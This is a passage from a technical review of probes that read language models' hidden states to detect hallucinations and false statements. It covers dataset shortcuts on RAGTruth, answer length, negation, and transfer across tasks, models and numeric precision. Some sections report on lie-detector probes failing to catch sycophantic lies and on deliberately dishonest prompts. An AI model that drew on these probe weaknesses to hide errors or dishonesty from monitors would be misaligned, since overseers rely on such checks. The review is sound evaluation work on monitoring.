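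On RAGTruth, the AUROC of the seven observers ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. Singh and colleagues present this as a gain of 7.4 to 10.3 percentage points over ReDeEP, but they compare a pooled result for six generators with ReDeEP's result for Llama-2-7B alone. Their test answers also come from RAGTruth's training portion, which they split again into training and test sets, and they do not report keeping answers to the same input together. Each input has six answers, so most of the test documents were probably also in the classifiers' training data. They also cut every document at 1,200 characters, or roughly 200 words, which probably lowered the scores, because a claim supported only further down would appear unsupported in the text the observer received.

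These problems affect comparisons with other studies more than comparisons among the seven observers, which all ran under the same conditions. An eighteenfold difference in observer size changed AUROC by only 0.023, and in the Grounding Probe's tests a nearly fivefold difference changed it by 0.015. A small observer may therefore be enough, and the extra pass would then take much less compute.

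## Shortcuts in the data that inflate detection scores

RAGTruth mixes three tasks and six generators, so a detector can score well on it without comparing any answer with its documents. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the general problem with an image classifier. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise grass and sand, and then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in one dataset but isn't what the classifier is supposed to detect. For hallucination detectors, possible shortcuts include the type of task, the length of the answer and the word "not".

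### The argument from task type

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, argue that a shortcut explains most of the best reported performance on RAGTruth. Their main example is ReDeEP, which scores how much a model uses the documents and its stored knowledge. The argument has four premises:

1. Hallucination rates differ greatly between tasks. In Llama-2-7B's answers, the rate is 86% for business descriptions (the data-to-text task), 52% for question answering and 46% for news summaries.
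2. Knowing the task is enough for a high score. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712 on this model's answers, compared with 0.733 for the token-level version of ReDeEP and 0.704 for SAPLMA.
3. Hidden states reveal the task. The input for a business description contains a record in JSON, a structured data format, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified these inputs with an AUROC of 1.0.
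4. Within a single task, where the rule is useless, ReDeEP does much worse. Its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67 across three tasks and three generators, although its pooled scores for those generators were 0.73 to 0.82.

The test set has 150 answers by Llama-2-7B for each task, and 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries contain hallucinations. (The rates in the first premise cover the whole benchmark.) The rule flags all 150 business descriptions, so it catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers, or 54%, and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 answers without hallucinations, or 12%. For a detector with only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of good answers it does not flag, so the rule's AUROC is (0.544 + 0.879) / 2 = 0.712.

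The counts also show why pooling tasks rewards the shortcut. AUROC is the share of pairs of one bad and one good answer that a detector ranks correctly, and in 73% of these pairs the two answers come from different tasks. ReDeEP's reported scores imply that it ranks about 80% of the cross-task pairs correctly, while the rule ranks 79% correctly, counting ties as half. On pairs from the same task, ReDeEP ranks about 55% correctly and the rule 50%.

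The argument depends mainly on the low scores within tasks, because premises 2 and 3 are weak evidence by themselves. Two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons, and a probe's ability to read the task from a hidden state doesn't show that ReDeEP, which works differently, responds to the task. Each within-task score is imprecise, since a detector that guesses will often score between 0.4 and 0.6 on 150 answers. The highest, 0.67, comes from Llama-2-13B's business descriptions, only 12 of which were free of hallucinations. But all nine scores are well below the pooled ones, so the conclusion about ReDeEP is convincing.

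It applies less well to trained probes. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden states, and it beat ReDeEP on every task, with reported scores of 0.69 on question answering, 0.66 on business descriptions and 0.64 on summaries. Its pooled score was 0.80, so mixing the tasks helped this probe too, but some signal remained within each task.

### Tests on SQuAD and Dolly

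A detector that relies on a shortcut should fail where the shortcut is missing. Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD, which pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage, and used Llama-3-70B to judge the answers against reference answers. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth did little better than guessing on these answers. The linear probe scored 0.514, SAPLMA 0.552 and ReDeEP 0.516. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that none of the methods generalises to new data.

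The linear probe's 0.514 may be less damaging than it looks, because it does not seem to be an AUROC. The paper also tests a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features, whose reported "AUC" can be calculated exactly from its precision and recall at one threshold. That "AUC" is the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of good answers not flagged. Most of the linear probe's figures fit the same pattern. If new data raises all of a probe's scores, the probe may flag every answer, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 even if it ranks the answers perfectly. The sparse-autoencoder classifier did flag every answer in several of these tests. The linear probe's 0.514 could therefore come from a misplaced threshold.

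SAPLMA's 0.552 does appear to be a true AUROC, but it is poor. ReDeEP scored 0.516 even when tuned on SQuAD itself, so its failure there was not specific to transfer from RAGTruth. Dolly, another set of answers written from supplied text, is a better test of transfer. On Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.622 for Llama-3-8B with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with those tuned on RAGTruth.

The definition of a bad answer also changes between datasets. RAGTruth's annotators marked any unsupported detail, while the SQuAD judge compared the answer with a reference. A correct answer that adds an unsupported detail could be labeled bad in RAGTruth and good in SQuAD, so a probe that had learned RAGTruth's standard would score lower on SQuAD.

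### The Grounding Probe within tasks and generators

The Grounding Probe, which reads an observer model's hidden states, has a much smaller drop in score than ReDeEP when the three tasks are evaluated separately. For the largest observer, Rathmayr and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled tasks and an average of 0.859 over the separate tasks. ReDeEP's score on Llama-2-7B's answers falls from 0.733 to an average of 0.536.

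The probe also beats the task rule on every generator's answers:

| Generator | Grounding Probe | Rule that flags business descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.811 | 0.776 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.824 | 0.762 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.886 | 0.727 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.842 | 0.712 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.865 | 0.759 |

For GPT-4 the lead is only 0.035, and with 42 bad answers among its 450 it could be chance.

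The scores for single tasks have a weakness of their own, which is that they still pool six generators. Niu and colleagues counted hallucinations in 272 of GPT-3.5's 1,033 business descriptions and in 983 of Llama-2-13B's. In question answering, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 paper, gives rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Ranking answers by their generator's hallucination rate therefore works within tasks too. The counts for the whole benchmark give these scores:

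| Task | Grounding Probe | Rule that knows only the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 0.880 | 0.85 |
| Question answering | 0.858 | 0.73 |
| News summaries | 0.838 | 0.78 |

On business descriptions, recognising the writer's style could in principle account for nearly all of the probe's score. The results for single generators rule out that explanation for the probe as a whole, but they pool the three tasks, so the probe could still gain from recognising the task. Rathmayr and colleagues do not report scores for one generator on one task, which would exclude both shortcuts. If the probe ranks 90% of the pairs from different tasks correctly, it needs an AUROC of only 0.68 within tasks to reach its overall 0.842 on Llama-2-7B's answers.

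### Why the two studies differ within tasks

Dubanowska and colleagues report 0.64 to 0.69 for a linear probe within tasks, and Rathmayr and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.88. Part of the gap comes from the choice of metric, since the lower figures seem to be balanced accuracies, which are usually smaller than AUROCs. If the scores of good and bad answers had normal distributions with equal spread, balanced accuracies of 0.64 to 0.69 would correspond to AUROCs of at least 0.69 to 0.76. The mix of generators also raises the higher figures, while the lower ones cover only Llama-2-7B.

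The probes also take different inputs. The Grounding Probe averages hidden states over the whole answer, while the other probe uses only the last token's hidden state. In the Grounding Probe's own tests, averaging clearly outperformed using a single token.

Limiting the probe's capacity may matter about as much. Without such a limit, the Grounding Probe overfitted badly even with 15,090 training answers. For one generator, RAGTruth has only about 2,500 training answers, fewer than the 4,096 weights of a linear probe on Llama-2-7B. Dubanowska and colleagues describe no comparable limit on their linear probe, so it may have memorised much of its training data.

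Whether the probe reads the generator's hidden states or an observer's probably matters less, judging by CH-Wang and colleagues' test with other Llama 2 models. But neither study varies this factor while holding the others fixed, and neither separates the effect of training size from the effects of averaging or capacity control. Researchers could do so by training the same averaged, regularised probe on both kinds of hidden states and testing it on one generator and one task at a time. Until then, the low scores are weak evidence that hidden states lack the information, and the high scores probably overstate how well a probe works within a task.

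### Answer length

Longer answers contain more hallucinations, if only because they have more room for them. If each sentence had a 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, independently of the others, 19% of four-sentence answers and 46% of twelve-sentence answers would contain at least one. Agnimo and colleagues found an even steeper rise in RAGTruth, where Llama-2-13B's hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of answers and 85% in the longest. Part of this rise comes from the task shortcut, since business descriptions are longer on average than answers to the other tasks and contain hallucinations more often.

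Answer length predicts errors, so a detector can reasonably use it. But length alone doesn't distinguish correct long answers from incorrect ones, and a service could count words without a probe.

Rathmayr and colleagues measured how much answer length contributes to their results. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on the pooled test set. When they sorted the answers into ten groups by length and compared only answers in the same group, the Grounding Probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the pooled score. Length alone was close to chance for business descriptions (0.482) and summaries (0.515), but reached 0.712 in question answering. The probe scored well above that in question answering (0.858), but they don't report a separate length-controlled score for that task.

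Careless labelling can make answer length look like a better sign of hallucination than it is. Many studies of short answers label an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE-L. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer is labelled a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

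*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares word-overlap labels with those of a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed much better with people. On Mistral-7B's answers to Google search questions, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.873 with the word-overlap labels and 0.669 with the judge's. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper finds that simple statistics, such as the average length of the sampled answers, often match or beat these detectors. It tests methods that need no labelled training data, but a probe trained on word-overlap labels could learn the same bias toward short answers.

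### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann looked for a shortcut in probes for truth. They rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA-30B, a model with 33 billion parameters, and trained it on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, which contain few negations. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and reversed the labels. Accuracy at the three layers they tried was as follows:

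| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts, topic left out of training | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because negating a sentence reverses the correct verdict. A probe that called every negated sentence false would have scored about 50%. The actual score was between the two, so neither explanation fits exactly, but in either case the probe was not detecting truth in general.

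Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would help, but they doubt that it can solve the whole problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and these tend to be widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would therefore score as well as one that detects "true", and the two would differ only on statements that nobody can label with confidence.

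A probe trained without truth labels also learned the shortcut of detecting negation. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that are far apart and add up to 1. On LLaMA-30B's last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group was true. Its accuracy at classifying statements as true or false was 55%.

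Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the problem comes more from the language model than from the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is good evidence that the problem is smaller in more capable models, although the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

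Removing this shortcut doesn't guarantee that a probe works on other kinds of data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that a later truth probe, trained on both affirmative and negated statements, can still perform poorly on chat conversations, which its training data did not include.

### Checks for a sound evaluation

The easiest way to check for shortcuts is to compare a detector with a trivial baseline. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with simple rules based on features of the dataset, and with a plain linear probe. On RAGTruth, a stricter baseline would be a single classifier that uses the task, the generator and the answer's length, but not the answer's content. A detector's lead over that baseline is better evidence that it detects hallucinations than its lead over the chance score of 0.5.

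Researchers should also report scores separately for each task and, where several models wrote the answers, for each model within a task. RAGTruth's test set is small for this purpose. It has only seven bad GPT-4 answers outside the business descriptions, too few for a useful AUROC on either of the other tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues have released the Grounding Probe's score for every test answer, so others could calculate the AUROC for the larger groups without running a model.

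Detection tests need to control for answer length separately, either by comparing answers of similar length, as in the Grounding Probe's test, or by building a matched test set. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) sorts answers into bins by length and matches hallucinated answers with sound ones from the same bin. On the matched sets, a classifier that used only length scored between 0.50 and 0.53 for all eight combinations of model and dataset. Matching discards data, leaving 746 answers in the smallest of the eight sets.

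Testing on a second dataset can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to check for, provided that dataset doesn't introduce new ones. The Grounding Probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.837 on question answering from HaluEval, but the hallucinations in that dataset came from a model told to produce them, which makes them unusually easy to detect. Chen and colleagues propose TRIVIA+, which has natural errors by three models, up to six human labels per answer and documents of up to 94,000 characters. RAGTruth's question-answering documents are all under 3,000 characters. To find more errors, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference, so TRIVIA+ is better suited to comparing detectors than to estimating how often models hallucinate.

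## Whether a probe works on new tasks, domains and models

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. If a hospital adopts a probe trained on encyclopedia questions, the topic changes, and the length of the answers, the kind of error that matters, the model that writes the text and the software that runs the model may change too. In published tests, a new topic or text-generating model has sometimes barely reduced a probe's performance, while a new task has often reduced it to near chance, as when detectors trained on RAGTruth were tested on SQuAD.

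If a probe's scores all rise by the same amount on new data, choosing a new threshold fixes the problem, but no threshold helps if good and bad answers now differ along another direction in the model's activations.

### Topics, tasks and languages

Obeso and colleagues tested their entity probes for Llama-3.3-70B on two datasets that they had kept out of training. The AUROCs were close to those on LongFact, which resembles the training data:

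| Test set | Linear probe | With adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.604 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

HealthBench is a mild test of generalization because its answers are also long, its errors are also invented entities, and the training prompts already covered subjects such as viral DNA replication. MATH is further from the training data because its solutions contain no entities to mark. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token and checked whether that score predicted a wrong answer. Part of the 0.864 could come from solution length, since a longer solution has more chances of a high score and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe (0.845) did no better on MATH than semantic entropy (0.852).

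Probes have done worse in tests on more varied tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on the other six. Three of the datasets contain general knowledge questions, two contain mathematical word problems, one contains biology questions, and one contains questions about a supplied passage. The models wrote their own answers, and another model judged them against the reference answers. Probes transferred well among the general knowledge datasets but lost much of their accuracy between most other pairs of datasets.

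To see why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the similarity was above 0.7 for the two most similar datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes with more similar directions also transferred better (correlation 0.59). When a penalty forced each probe to use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

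Calling two directions "orthogonal" because their cosine is below 0.5 overstates how different they are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. A correlation of 0.59 also means that similarity accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer. The finding that transfer is poor does not depend on either measure.

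Other studies found similar losses. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons instead of whole hidden states. Across six domains, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third. Neither PEP nor a linear probe transferred reliably.

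A probe can transfer poorly even between two datasets on the same subject. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.630 on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. Anchored probes, which replace the raw hidden state with its similarity to the hidden states of a fixed set of reference texts, reached 0.753. On trivia questions, anchoring raised AUROC by up to 0.131 when the dataset changed, but it made almost no difference in classifying harmful content (0.779 against 0.783).

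Surprisingly, a probe trained on invented names did better on mathematics than one trained on mathematics. The comparison is only a rough one, because the studies used different models, labels and ways of scoring a solution. Obeso and colleagues also trained on a much wider range of prompts, which may have mattered more than training on the same subject.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors trained on English answers also transferred poorly to other languages. Pooling training data from English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu brought the scores close to those of detectors trained on each language separately. The paper's explanation is that right and wrong answers may be almost perfectly separable within each language but require a different classifier in each.

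### Answer length and conversation length

Short answers take much less work to label than long ones, because a trivia answer needs only one check. Obeso and colleagues therefore tested whether a probe could learn from short answers alone. They trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either TriviaQA, which has short answers, or LongFact, which has long ones, and tested them on both. On long answers, the probes trained on short ones had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones. Training on more short answers helped, but the gap remained. On short answers, the probes trained on long ones had an AUROC less than 0.05 lower than those trained on short ones.

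A long answer contains many names and dates surrounded by ordinary text, so a probe trained on long answers learns to score both. A probe trained only on the answers to trivia questions has not been trained to give the surrounding text a low score. An operator who wants to check long answers should therefore include at least some labelled long answers in the training data.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes performed poorly on long contexts and conversations of several turns. Those probes detect misuse, but hallucination probes also read hidden states and could fail for the same reasons. The Grounding Probe has not been tested on long inputs, since the longest input in RAGTruth's test set is only about two thirds of the probe's 4,096-token limit.

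### Kinds of error

Two datasets can share a task and still contain different errors. Rathmayr and colleagues trained the Grounding Probe on RAGTruth alone and applied it to HaluEval. The ranges cover the four observer models:

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| News summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Conversation | Not in RAGTruth | 0.682–0.804 |

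The drop on conversation is unsurprising because the probe's training data contained no conversations. But RAGTruth contains summaries, and the probe's score still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on HaluEval's summaries. HaluEval's errors may differ in kind because a model was told to produce them, but that is also true of its question-answering part, where the probe did well. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe will transfer from one dataset to another just because both cover the same task.

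Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on simple sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on statements that require combining or counting facts, increasing the difficulty of the reasoning in controlled steps. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes still worked on negated sentences and on pairs of facts, but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities.

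Training on a slightly harder task did not solve the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained usable information that the first probe did not use. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Harder statements are also longer, so length may explain some of the loss.

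Transfer from arithmetic to facts was much better. Probes trained on single-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks, so a failure in one direction doesn't imply a failure in the other.

The choice of layer also affects transfer, and a test on familiar data cannot reveal how. Probes trained on simple affirmative sentences were already nearly perfect on such sentences at layer 4. On negated sentences, however, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked almost every pair of true and false sentences in the wrong order. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An operator who chose the earliest layer with a good score would have picked one where the probe confuses negation with falsehood.

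Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect false statements made to please a user. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions without any context, then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie. The probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases.

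Training a base model into a chat model seems to make this worse. Probes trained on four types of ordinary statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. A transfer result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if neither version was trained on a probe's score.

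### Changes in the prompt

Probes for errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer transferred well between prompts. Simhi and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt: instructions to be truthful, invented personas, a typo-filled story about two students, and realistic requests. A linear classifier trained on hidden states from one kind of prompt came within 5% of one trained on the target kind, even though different prompts often caused errors on different questions. The sets of errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by only 0.29 to 0.47, where 1 means identical sets.

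Poulis and colleagues found that changing the prompt can make a probe much less effective. They compared hidden states after a statement alone and after the same statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probe directions in the two conditions were almost at right angles, and at some layers AUROC dropped sharply when a probe trained in one condition was tested in the other.

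These results are compatible. Poulis and colleagues also found that training probes with differently worded instructions produced very similar directions. The large change came from asking the model to judge a statement at all, whereas all of Simhi and colleagues' prompts asked it to answer a question. Rewording an instruction may therefore be fairly safe, but changing the model's task is not.

### Does failed transfer rule out a general signal?

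Azizian and colleagues conclude from probes' failures to transfer between tasks that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. Ying and colleagues reject this inference because a probe learns whatever best predicts its training labels, so it can fail elsewhere even if the hidden states contain a signal that works everywhere.

A made-up example with two numbers per hidden state shows how a probe can fail in a new domain. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. In domain A, bad answers average 1 higher than good ones on the first number and 3 higher on the second. The best probe for A gives the second number three times the weight of the first and has an AUROC of 0.99. In domain B, bad answers again average 1 higher on the first number, but the second number is the same for both classes on average. The probe from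 A has an AUROC of only 0.59 in B because it gives most of its weight to the second number, which no longer separates the classes. The first number alone would have an AUROC of 0.76 in both domains, but no one could tell from A's data that only the first number would work in B.

Comparing directions by cosine similarity can also mislead. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, where a difference between two probes has almost no effect on their scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions effectively mattered. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

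similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √[(w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂)]

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first activation value has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, the weighted similarity is 0.83, and the probes rank most answers alike.

This measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, predicted AUROC between domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The strong fit is partly expected, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe that closely agrees with it must also do well. The measure is useful for explaining transfer but can't predict it for an unlabelled domain, because training the domain's own probe requires labels.

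Azizian and colleagues have a stronger argument than the low cosines. They used labels from the seventh task to search for the best combination of the other six tasks' probes, and it still did worse than the seventh task's own probe. The six probes therefore cannot be combined into the best direction for the seventh task, but there could still be a shared direction that none of them found, as in the two-number example.

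### What training on every domain promises

Ying and colleagues looked for a general direction by training a probe on all their domains together: five types of ordinary statement (true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), sycophantic lies, a set with reversed expectations, and several existing honesty tests. Probes trained on one of the five ordinary types worked well on the other four, but single-domain probes often failed on the sycophantic and reversed sets. The joint probe did about as well on every domain as the best single-domain probe.

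The worst transfer result, an AUROC of 0.28, came from a probe trained on the reversed set and tested on ordinary statements. In the reversed set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. A probe that learns to flag true statements will tend to flag them in the ordinary set too, where they are not lies. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.72, so the probe still carries information about truth, but the label means something different in the two sets.

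The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general signal than it appears, because a single direction can work in many domains even if their signals are unrelated. Suppose a model's activations contain seven uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1, and in each of seven domains bad answers average 3 higher on a different one. Each domain's own probe then has an AUROC of 0.98. A single probe that adds up all seven numbers has an AUROC of 0.79 in every domain, or more than 0.99 if the difference is 10 instead of 3. In an eighth domain, where the signal is in an eighth number, the combined probe would still be at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

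Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training one probe on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes, and only slightly worse than using each task's own probe. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for detection but not something the model uses when it answers. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B's internal state along directions specific to one domain, most of these made the model favour correct answers to factual questions slightly more. Pushing along the general direction had the opposite effect.

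The mixture can't be the whole explanation, because probes for the five ordinary types transferred to one another without joint training. Ying and colleagues think that directions of every degree of generality coexist. This explains both the successes and the failures better than the idea that truth has one direction or that every task has its own.

The relevant test for an operator is performance on a domain left out of training, and results are mixed. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, AUROC fell substantially every time. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing among them did not help. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), which studies the detection of wrong steps in written reasoning, reports AUROCs from 0.592 to 0.913 depending on which dataset was left out. A second, "student" detector scored up to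 0.40 lower. But Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer between tasks.

Varied training data therefore makes it more likely that an unseen domain shares a direction with something the probe has learned, but doesn't guarantee it. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, and warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

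A cautious threshold is a poor substitute for transfer. Azizian and colleagues tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled data to set a threshold that should keep an error rate below a chosen limit. They wanted the probe to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers as correct on a task left out of training:

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 52% |
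| Conformal prediction | 25% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction designed for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

With standard conformal prediction, the probe met the limit on accepted wrong answers on average, but at the 80th percentile of the test tasks it accepted 47% of them. With the stricter version, it accepted 23% at that percentile, which is within the limit, but it rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

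### Another model's text and another model's hidden states

When the probe and the model it reads stay the same but a different model generates the text, performance drops only slightly. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters for five models and used each probe to score the answers of the other four models. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model generated the text, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Training data was also reusable, as a probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well (within 0.02) whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B.

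Rathmayr and colleagues found an even smaller drop in performance for the Grounding Probe. They removed one of RAGTruth's six generators from training and tested the probe on that generator's answers. Because all six had answered the same inputs, they also ran a version in which no test input appeared in training. The average change in AUROC was −0.003, with results for single generators between −0.018 and +0.013. They take this to mean that an unseen generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. But three of the six are Llama 2 models, so a probe tested on one of them was still trained on answers from the other two. The drop could also be larger for a current model that makes subtler errors than these 2023 models.

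These small losses apply to labels for truth or support. Simhi and colleagues studied errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, and found that a probe was less effective at detecting them when its training data was not specific to that model.

*CHORD* (2026) tested whether a probe's weights work on the hidden states of a different model, using three models of about 8 billion parameters whose hidden states have the same length. Three kinds of detector, including SAPLMA, worked well on the model they were trained for but fell to near chance on the others. This is expected, because nothing in training makes the 500th number in one model's hidden state mean the same as the 500th number in another's.

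Anchoring is one possible remedy, since similarities to the same reference texts are easier to compare across models than raw numbers. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* also reports stable AUROCs, between 0.901 and 0.917, whichever model supplied the training data. Its detector uses the geometry of how hidden states move during reasoning, which may differ less between models than the individual numbers do. The detector's scores varied much more when the dataset changed, so in this case moving to new data was harder than moving to a new model.

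### Precision and input templates

A probe can also fail when the text and the model stay the same but the software changes. Operators often store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The accidental mismatch of precision during the Grounding Probe's development lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, and a drop of 0.16 is as large as those caused by many changes of task.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* found almost no effect in a much larger test of 768 probes trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam. When the probes read the prompt, changing the numerical format and the number of texts processed together (the batch size) after training never shifted their accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points and changed only 0.076% of individual verdicts.

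That test used 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats. Rathmayr and colleagues don't specify the mismatch behind their losses. If it involved 4-bit weights, which they used in some other experiments, the disturbance would have been far larger than that from ordinary rounding. Aiersilan's probes reached AUROCs of up to 0.998 on HaluEval's questions with the models' weights stored in 4 bits for both training and testing, so low precision is not a problem in itself. The safest approach is to train a probe on hidden states from the exact configuration that will run in service.

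Even a stable probe can give unstable verdicts on text that a model is generating. In one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs and the twentieth for 25%. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of the verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched. This instability comes from the generator, because the probe was given different text. With 32-bit numbers, no generated token changed.

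One combination, Gemma-3-4B with float16, failed completely because the model's hidden states exceeded the largest number that float16 can store, so a probe had no valid input.

The Grounding Probe's exact input template also matters, including the space before the answer, which affects how the text splits into tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report how much changing the template hurts performance, but the effect of adding a question in Poulis and colleagues' tests suggests the loss could be large.

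### Labels that match the deployment

An operator who has few suitable labels may be tempted to use a larger dataset made for another purpose. Rathmayr and colleagues compared RAGTruth's 15,090 human-labelled answers with 428,619 question-answering examples (100,000 for Llama 3.1 8B). The larger set contained no supporting documents, and its labels recorded how many words an answer shared with a reference. They then tested both sets of probes on RAGTruth:

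| Observer | Larger set, no documents | RAGTruth, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.642 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.723 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.662 | 0.894 |

The probes trained on the smaller set, RAGTruth, scored 0.162 to 0.236 higher. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probes trained on the larger set also used different layers and 4-bit weights, and did not reduce each hidden state to 512 components. When the RAGTruth probes also skipped this reduction, they scored lower and their lead shrank to between 0.080 and 0.208. This second comparison probably understates RAGTruth's advantage, because probes trained on 15,090 answers overfit more than probes trained on many times as many.

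RAGTruth also had an advantage because the test answers came from it and were labelled to the same standards. An operator would want to reproduce this match by labelling answers from the service itself, using the definition of an error that the service will use. The larger set taught the probe to recognise answers that match a reference, and adding more such examples would not show it what an unsupported answer looks like next to a document.

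## Probes compared with checkers that read only the text

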